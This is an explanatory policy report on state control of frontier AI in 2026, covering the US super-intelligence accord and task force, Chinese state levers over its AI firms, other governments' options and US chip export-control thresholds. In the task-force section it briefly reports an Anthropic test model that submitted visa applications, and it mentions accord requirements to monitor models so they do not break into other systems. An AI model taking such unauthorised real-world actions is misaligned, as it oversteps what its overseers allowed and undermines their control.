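On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Staff monitor the abilities and behaviour of models during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
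- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, at least until the signatories agree on standards, largely decide what counts as passing. An auditor that depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Still, a board that has received a critical report can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the problems, which could matter in a lawsuit or investigation.

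Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Compliance depends on publicity and on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with a government that buys their products and has already stopped a release.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff,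 Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and what the Force calls "model control and accountability". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, according to a White House account.

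Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The same week, the Force's leaders told all AI companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action.

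Congress has given the Force no power to fine a company or block a release, so its warning carries no legal penalty of its own. Its members have more power in their regular jobs, since the FTC can investigate and sue companies and the Pentagon can end contracts. But none of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, whose export order stopped Fable 5.

On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. It will pursue foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters who compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This adds prosecutors to the effort, though mainly to act against people who attack or abuse the technology.

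### Federal data and computers

The government can also attract companies with computers and data they cannot easily buy. The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, with some of the world's largest scientific computers and decades of experimental data. Under the Genesis Mission, it is combining these into a platform where scientists can train models on federal data and use AI to plan and run experiments. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia.

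The department decides who can use the data. The leading developers probably want the data more than the machines, since they already have access to enormous computing power. Small companies and universities have more reason to want the machines. Any developer that dislikes the conditions can decline and continue its own research, so the Genesis Mission gives the government little control over frontier models.

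The Genesis Mission is moving closer to defence work. In its June memorandum, the White House told the Energy Department to use the programme to develop AI with private partners for national security missions. It also ordered a plan for highly secure computing centres and a test range for military and intelligence uses. If Congress pays for them, agencies could run and adapt more models on their own machines, where suppliers would find it harder to interfere.

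### What the Defense Production Act would allow

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. The government can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. It can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. A president could plausibly use these powers to give the military priority for chips, data-centre capacity or a model that a company already sells. The Act also lets the government finance new production and demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on the largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

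It is much less clear whether the Act could force a developer to change its model. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to remove the company's limits on Claude. Under the Act's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never offered a Claude without those limits. The government could reply that it wants the same software under a different contract, but that reply would be weaker if Anthropic had to retrain the model to comply. The Pentagon turned to the supply-chain laws instead, so the lawsuits that followed did not settle the question.

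The Defense Production Act does not let a president take over an AI company. Its original power to requisition property expired in 1953, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Act also contains no system for approving or refusing new models on safety grounds. Congress has to renew most of it periodically.

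### Where the United States stands

A government can play five roles: customer, funder, regulator of releases, director of research and owner. The United States plays all of them to some degree except owner. It buys from most of the leading developers, but its contracts are small compared with their other income and their spending. Its funding goes mostly to research away from the frontier. It directs scientific work through the Genesis Mission, but companies still decide which frontier models to build and how to train them.

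The US government exerts the most control over frontier AI when it regulates releases, even though the June executive order disclaims any licensing system. The Commerce Department stopped two models with one letter and kept the option of doing so again, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after only a request. A company planning its next release has to allow for an order like the one of 12 June, but no published standard specifies what would trigger one.

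## How does the Chinese state direct and use its AI companies?

The Chinese government has more ways to direct DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which build several of China's best models, than the US government has to direct OpenAI or Anthropic. The Chinese government does not own the three companies, but it sets national targets for using AI, invests in developers, decides which chatbots may serve the public, and can stop a researcher from leaving the country. Most of these powers come from published laws and plans, but outsiders know much less about how often officials use them to change what a company builds.

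### Plans and money

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The policy promotes AI in six areas, from scientific research to public administration, and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the programme. Ministries, provinces and state-owned companies take their priorities from such plans and then look for AI products to buy. The plans don't require private developers to train particular models, so any effect on frontier research is indirect.

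The state also invests in AI companies through its National AI Industry Investment Fund, which put about $150 million into DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. This was only 2% of the round, although the fund had at one point planned to lead it. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that the fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights, but its voting power is small. A stock-exchange filing described in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* implies that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan, which would make the fund's stake roughly 0.3%. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control.

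State-linked investors came back with far more money in October. They supplied 27% of a second round worth 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion), according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*, which relays figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The telecom operator China Mobile and the broker CITIC Securities each invested 8 billion yuan. Company records in 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, show that the new investors share a 17.3% stake through a partnership and have no votes. If they all paid the same price, the state-linked investors own slightly less than 5% of DeepSeek through the partnership, which gives them no formal control.

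Local governments also subsidise computing. Cities such as Shanghai issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. Press reports from late 2025 described provinces cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The cuts partly offset the cost of those chips' higher electricity use. No reliable national total exists, so any estimate of the share of a developer's costs that the state covers is a guess.

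### Permission to operate

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions. The rules exempt research and models not offered to the public in China, so they control what a chatbot may say but only indirectly what a company may train.

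The regulator can also investigate developers it has registered. In September 2026 it was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a press report relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, a state-backed investor also holds 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary and can appoint a director. The branches and the shareholding are documented, but their influence over models is inferred, because there is little public evidence of a party branch changing a training run or a release.

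The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. An agency could plausibly use the law to demand user data or technical help from a developer. No public case shows this happening to a frontier developer, but because the law requires secrecy, the lack of cases is weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Keeping people and companies in China

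Beijing has long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. Since early 2026 it has also restricted travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). By September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions. Separate public rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September and cover possible breaches of industrial and technological security.

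There is better evidence of the state blocking the sale of an AI company. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes AI agents, for $2 billion. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and made Meta unwind it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains how a newer measure would make such cases routine. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before control of certain Chinese technologies passes to a foreign owner. Under the ministry's draft rules, they would also need a licence, even if they moved their headquarters abroad.

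### Which developers depend on the state?

Liang's hedge fund financed DeepSeek until 2026, and most of the company's capital still comes from Liang, technology companies and private investors. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its large commercial business. Moonshot grew on venture capital and investment from Alibaba. All three depend on the state mainly for permission to operate, though they also benefit from state customers and subsidised computing. Z.ai is somewhat closer to the state, since it grew out of Tsinghua University and took money from several city governments' funds.

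The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are state laboratories that rely on government support and work on public research priorities. They publish models and train researchers who later join companies, but no state laboratory appeared among the eight leading developers in June 2026. If one refused an instruction, the government could replace its director or cut its budget. DeepSeek's investors have no such power over its founder, Liang Wenfeng, though a regulator could still keep the company's chatbot off the market.

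Huawei is formally owned by its employees and makes both AI chips and models. It depends on the state more than the private model developers do, because state-owned companies buy much of its equipment and government policy steers buyers away from foreign chips. Beijing has refused to let in Nvidia's H200, for example, which leaves Huawei a larger market. DeepSeek has also worked with Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to make their products better at running powerful models, and its V4 model runs on Huawei chips.

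### What the military buys

The Chinese government encourages civilian companies and universities to work for China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), under a policy called military-civil fusion. Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a subset by hand. They identified 1,560 winning organisations and looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

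The biggest individual winners were old defence suppliers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90. But 243 of the 338 suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies. The only one of the 243 to win 20 or more contracts was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek.

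So neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba can be among the largest winners, but the PLA may still use their models. An army unit can download an open-weight model for free, or hire a contractor who builds a product on one, and the developer's name need not appear in any notice.

McFaul and colleagues didn't see any classified contracts and don't claim that the public notices are representative. Chinese companies' ownership is often obscure, so some of the 243 probably have hidden ties to the state. An award doesn't prove that the supplier delivered a working system or that soldiers use it. The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years. In 2021, CSET judged the PLA's AI spending to be roughly equal to the US military's, so the notices probably cover only a small part of it.

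A newer CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined thousands of the military's requests for proposals from the same two years. According to CSET's summary, the PLA wanted AI for every domain of warfare, including tools to combine data from many sensors, help commanders make decisions and select targets. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also lists drone swarms and deepfake tools. Requests are better evidence of intentions than award notices are, but even weaker evidence of working weapons, since the army may ask for things nobody can build.

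Civilian universities also do military AI work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons at sea. Military use of civilian AI research is well documented, but there is much less evidence that the PLA directs the companies building frontier models.

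### Is Beijing racing for general AI?

Some observers think the Chinese government is coordinating a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or exceed human thinking. Others think the government mainly wants factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, while the leading laboratories pursue their own goals.

Both sides can cite official statements. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or simply "general-purpose AI", a term that would cover an ordinary chatbot. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The AI Plus targets measure adoption and set no date for AGI.

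Some Chinese scholars have wanted their country to race for AGI. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who heads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed giving AGI the same priority China once gave to its nuclear weapons and first satellite. The state funds some AGI work, including at Zhu's institute, but the central government has not announced a project on that scale. There is also no public evidence that it is pooling the country's scarce chips for a single developer, which would be an obvious first step.

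DeepSeek aims for AGI. Liang repeated this goal to investors in May 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*), and he puts AGI research ahead of short-term profit. So not all leading Chinese laboratories have purely commercial aims. But Liang's ambition is poor evidence of a government plan, because he was pursuing AGI before the state invested, and some of his investors have pushed him to charge for more products.

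The adoption view fits the public record better. The 2026 restrictions on travel and company sales show that Beijing now treats frontier developers as strategic assets, but a government would want to protect a valuable export industry whether or not it was racing for AGI. A secret programme could still exist without appearing in these sources.

### Open weights and the October draft

Publishing weights gives China influence abroad because foreign companies and researchers build their products on Chinese models. They may come to rely on new Chinese releases, and they get models trained under Chinese content rules. But the state gives up control over how people use and retrain a published model. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

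Beijing wants the influence that open AI brings but worries about losing control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, connects this to a long-standing official formula that gives development and security equal weight, and concludes that the leadership had not yet decided how to balance them. Earlier in July, officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

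The Commerce Ministry's draft of 16 October would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for 17 more. The core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model meets any of these tests:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above this level as of 20 October; the largest had used about a fifth as much.
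- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights). ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models of this size, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or efficiency. The draft names no official ranking, so this test leaves officials the most discretion.

Models trained on data that the state classes as important could also need a licence, whatever their size, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

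*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. However, running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* reports that developers have asked whether they could still train on foreign-owned servers, which some use to access chips they cannot import.

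The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also calls the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Chinese analysts argue that China now has core technologies of its own to protect, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

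The draft does not ban open weights. It exempts technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. Automatic approval would still give the ministry a record of releases and a procedure it could tighten later. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of open models.

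On 3 December 2026 the catalogue changes were still a proposal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Only the registration requirement was in force, but companies had already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen without publishing its weights. Alibaba may have been anticipating the proposed rules, but it also had a commercial reason, since it can charge for access to a model that nobody else can download.

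## What can other governments build or buy?

All eight companies at the top of the June 2026 ranking were American or Chinese. A government elsewhere can train its own model, host foreign chips, buy access to a foreign model, adapt an open-weight one, or share the cost with other states. Each option leaves it dependent on other countries for something important, usually including chips, because American companies design most of the AI chips on sale outside China.

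### What each option leaves abroad

A government gets the most control if it trains its own model or pays a national company to do so. It holds the weights, and nobody abroad can switch the model off. But it still has to import chips, so a foreign government can delay the next version. It may also spend a lot on a model worse than one it could download for free.

Hosting foreign chips brings investment and puts the machines under the host country's laws. But the owner, often an American cloud company, still decides who uses them, and the US still regulates the chips after they arrive. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre may need new American authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

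Buying access gives a country a leading model immediately, but the supplier keeps the weights and can withdraw the service. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, chose this option, announcing a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 on 2 November 2026. ADNOC wants to coordinate production and trading on OpenAI's platform, and expects to prepare in hours plans that used to take months, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). The more work it moves there, the more an interruption would disrupt its operations. It has a partial fallback in ENERGYai, its own system, built around a 70-billion-parameter language model.

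Adapting an open-weight model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, and the country keeps its copy whatever the original developer does later. In 2025, AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version of its Sea-Lion model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and a university in Abu Dhabi used Qwen for its K2 Think reasoning model. Both projects depend on foreign developers for better base models, and their models may inherit biases from Qwen's training.

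Countries that pool resources can afford machines that none of them would buy alone. The chips are still foreign, and the countries have to agree on where to put the machines and who can use them.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gained the broadest access to American AI chips of any Gulf state in return for investment and security commitments. In May 2025 the UAE and US governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

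Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the project. The project's first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt site that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. The first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026. In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that part as almost finished, though The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

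In November 2025 Washington authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A rule of 10 July 2026 went much further, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out. BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close allies, but kept the licence requirement for AI chips with three exceptions:

- UAE government agencies can receive them without a licence. State-owned companies are not included, so ADNOC has no licence-free access of its own.
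- G42 and its cloud division, Core42, can also receive them, but only until 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise.
- Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, can receive them for their operations in the UAE, with no expiry date.

G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply to keep their status. BIS did not define the term, which might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake. Export-control experts said they had never seen such a condition, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). In July, Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become mostly American-owned. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without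 restructuring, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). G42 has not said publicly which it will do.

The Commerce Department gave the UAE's support in the war against Iran as one reason for the new status. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI investment with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoun and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by Trump's family. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Either way, the UAE won its access partly through support in the war, investment and diplomacy, so a smaller country with equally secure data centres could not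 count on the same terms.

The war has also made the plan more expensive. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters reported in September that officials now plan to spread the rest of the campus across several sites, with air defences and some buildings underground. Each site needs its own power connection and cooling, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

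Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 Washington authorised Humain to buy as many GB300 equivalents as G42 could, subject to security and reporting requirements, and Saudi Arabia raised its planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Humain and Nvidia announced plans for up to 600,000 chips over three years, about 17 times the authorised number. The July 2026 rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain's suppliers still needed licences.

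### France and the European Union

The French company Mistral is Europe's strongest attempt to train its own frontier models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Three months later it released the open-weight Mistral Large 3, trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. France's armed forces have since agreed to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure, where no foreign supplier can cut off the service. But Mistral depends on Nvidia for chips and had no model in the top eight in June 2026.

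The European Union wants to pool money for much larger sites. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest for 60 possible sites in 16 countries, though these did not commit anyone to build. Even if each chip did the work of two or three H100s, five completed sites would together have less compute than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

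France is also relying on foreign partners. In May 2025 Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, announced a campus near Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, which they aimed to open in 2028. The campus would give French developers more compute in France, but it would use Emirati money and American chips.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has concentrated on learning what foreign models can do. Its AI Security Institute, which costs about £66 million a year, tests models from leading developers, sometimes before release. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart ran pre-release tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

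The British government can learn about a dangerous ability from early testing, but testing doesn't give it the weights or a right to use the model later. Developers grant access for testing voluntarily, so the institute has to remain useful to them.

Britain also owns some computing power. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. Its 5,448 Nvidia chips are roughly comparable to H100s, so it has about 0.3% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It can support academic research and safety work but is far too small to compete at the frontier. The government plans to expand public AI computing 20-fold by 2030.

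### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore is more important as a trading hub, and most of the chips sold through it never enter the country. According to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips.

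Since November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to five new destinations, including both countries. American-headquartered recipients are exempt if they meet monthly reporting requirements, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Microsoft can therefore keep bringing chips into its Malaysian data centres while a local competitor waits for a licence.

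Singapore and Malaysia both chose to cooperate. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered on 17 November to help with American checks on companies there, and said his government already tracks how local data centres use the chips. The same day, Singaporean and American officials agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply, although he was unsure how the rules would affect individual companies. He had also said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

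These governments had good reason to cooperate. ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* explains that BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how well a country's export controls work and how closely it coordinates with American enforcement. The Commerce Department has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

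### The American offer of complete systems

The US government also wants partners to buy complete AI systems, not just chips. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages for particular countries or regions. Each package includes chips, servers, networking, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as healthcare or education. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, equity investments, and technical assistance.

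Each group of companies must say which countries it wants to supply, who would build, own and operate the data centres, and what federal help it needs. It must also comply with US export controls, including the rules on who may use the equipment. The programme doesn't replace export licences, so a buyer could choose an approved package and still have to wait for its chips.

A complete package would help a country with little technical expertise, but the country would then depend on American suppliers at every level. That dependence is partly intended, since the order aims to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from America's adversaries. A buyer could protect itself by demanding the right to run other models on the same machines.

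### When access became uncertain

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how little notice foreign customers might get before losing access, even in allied countries. A ministry that had bought access could only wait or move its work to another model, but one that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

On 20 November Trump threatened American companies that build AI data centres abroad with "a tremendous tax". He first said he would not allow such projects, then that companies could go ahead but would have to pay. WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reports that he had not told his staff about the idea and that it was unclear how he would enforce it. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) adds that he gave no rate or timetable and named no projects, and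 that Congress holds the constitutional power to tax.

The threat conflicts with the rest of his policy. In July his administration had cleared eight American companies to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence, and the exports programme may involve American-owned data centres in other countries. If Congress passed such a tax, partner governments would probably have to offer companies more generous terms or own more of the data centres themselves.

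### Leverage or a push towards China?

Supporters of American control argue that dependence keeps chips secure, because a country that wants more chips has a strong reason to guard the ones it already has. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China supports this view, as do Singapore's offer of inspections and Malaysia's disclosure plan. These commitments don't prove that no chips will leak, but Washington would have had trouble getting them without something valuable to withhold.

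The opposing argument is that unpredictable access to American chips makes Chinese suppliers more attractive. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei chips, with 3,000 of them due by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Malaysia was evidently considering an alternative, but the withdrawal suggests that it feared the American response. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips themselves, so Huawei would struggle to replace Nvidia as a large foreign customer's supplier.

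Models are much easier to replace than chips, so Washington has much more leverage over chips than over models. Singapore and Abu Dhabi both adapted Qwen while continuing to rely on American chips. They did so before the 2026 restrictions, which now give other governments an additional reason to do the same.

But Chinese models carry a similar risk. If Beijing adopts its October draft on technology exports, foreign governments would keep any models they had already downloaded, but the release of new models might need Beijing's approval.

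## How do export controls on chips and models work?

US leverage over other countries' AI plans depends on rules that specify which chips need an export licence, and for which destinations and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten those rules repeatedly since October 2022, often because chip designers or Chinese customers had found a legal way around the previous version. The 2022 rule was based on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Later rules took account of the chip's size and memory, and the newest also depends on who rents it.

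BIS has issued most of these changes as interim final rules, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. BIS (2023) argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. But this gives companies little time to study the rules before they have to obey them. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculations the following year.

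### October 2022: two limits on one chip

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send a data-centre chip to China if the chip reached both of these limits:

- Processing: 4,800 or more, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.
- Chip-to-chip speed: 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more in and out of the chip, not counting its memory.

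BIS included chip-to-chip speed because the thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, and slow connections make them spend more time waiting. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 624 by 8 bits gives a score of 4,992. The chip communicates at 600 GB/s, so it just met both thresholds for control.

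A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia reduced the connection speed. It sold China the A800, which had the A100's processing power but communicated with other chips at 400 GB/s. It later made the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the connection cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. This was legal, and the slower chips were still good enough to train strong models. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

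The 2022 rule also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips. Without that, a Chinese company could have designed an equivalent of the A100 and had TSMC make it in Taiwan.

### October 2023: TPP and performance density

A year later BIS stopped using chip-to-chip speed and adopted performance density instead, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also gave the processing measure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a simpler definition:

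TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second by the manufacturers' count, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. In 16-bit arithmetic it performs half as many operations of twice the length, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second in its data sheet, but the chip reaches that figure only when it can skip half of them because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero. BIS counts performance without this shortcut.

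Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the area made with advanced transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

The 2023 rule used the two measures to define two categories of chip on the US control list. Exporters need a licence to send chips in either category to China, though they could send some chips in the lower category after notifying BIS and waiting for a response.

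| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Upper (3A090.a) |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Lower (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Lower (3A090.b) |

The A800 and H800 both have a TPP above 4,800, so slowing their connections no longer kept them outside the controls. The performance density rule stops designers from avoiding the TPP threshold by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a designer split a chip with a TPP of 8,000 into four chips of 2,000 each and sold them as a set, each would be well under 4,800. But if each measured 200 square millimetres, its performance density would be 10, which would still put it in the upper category.

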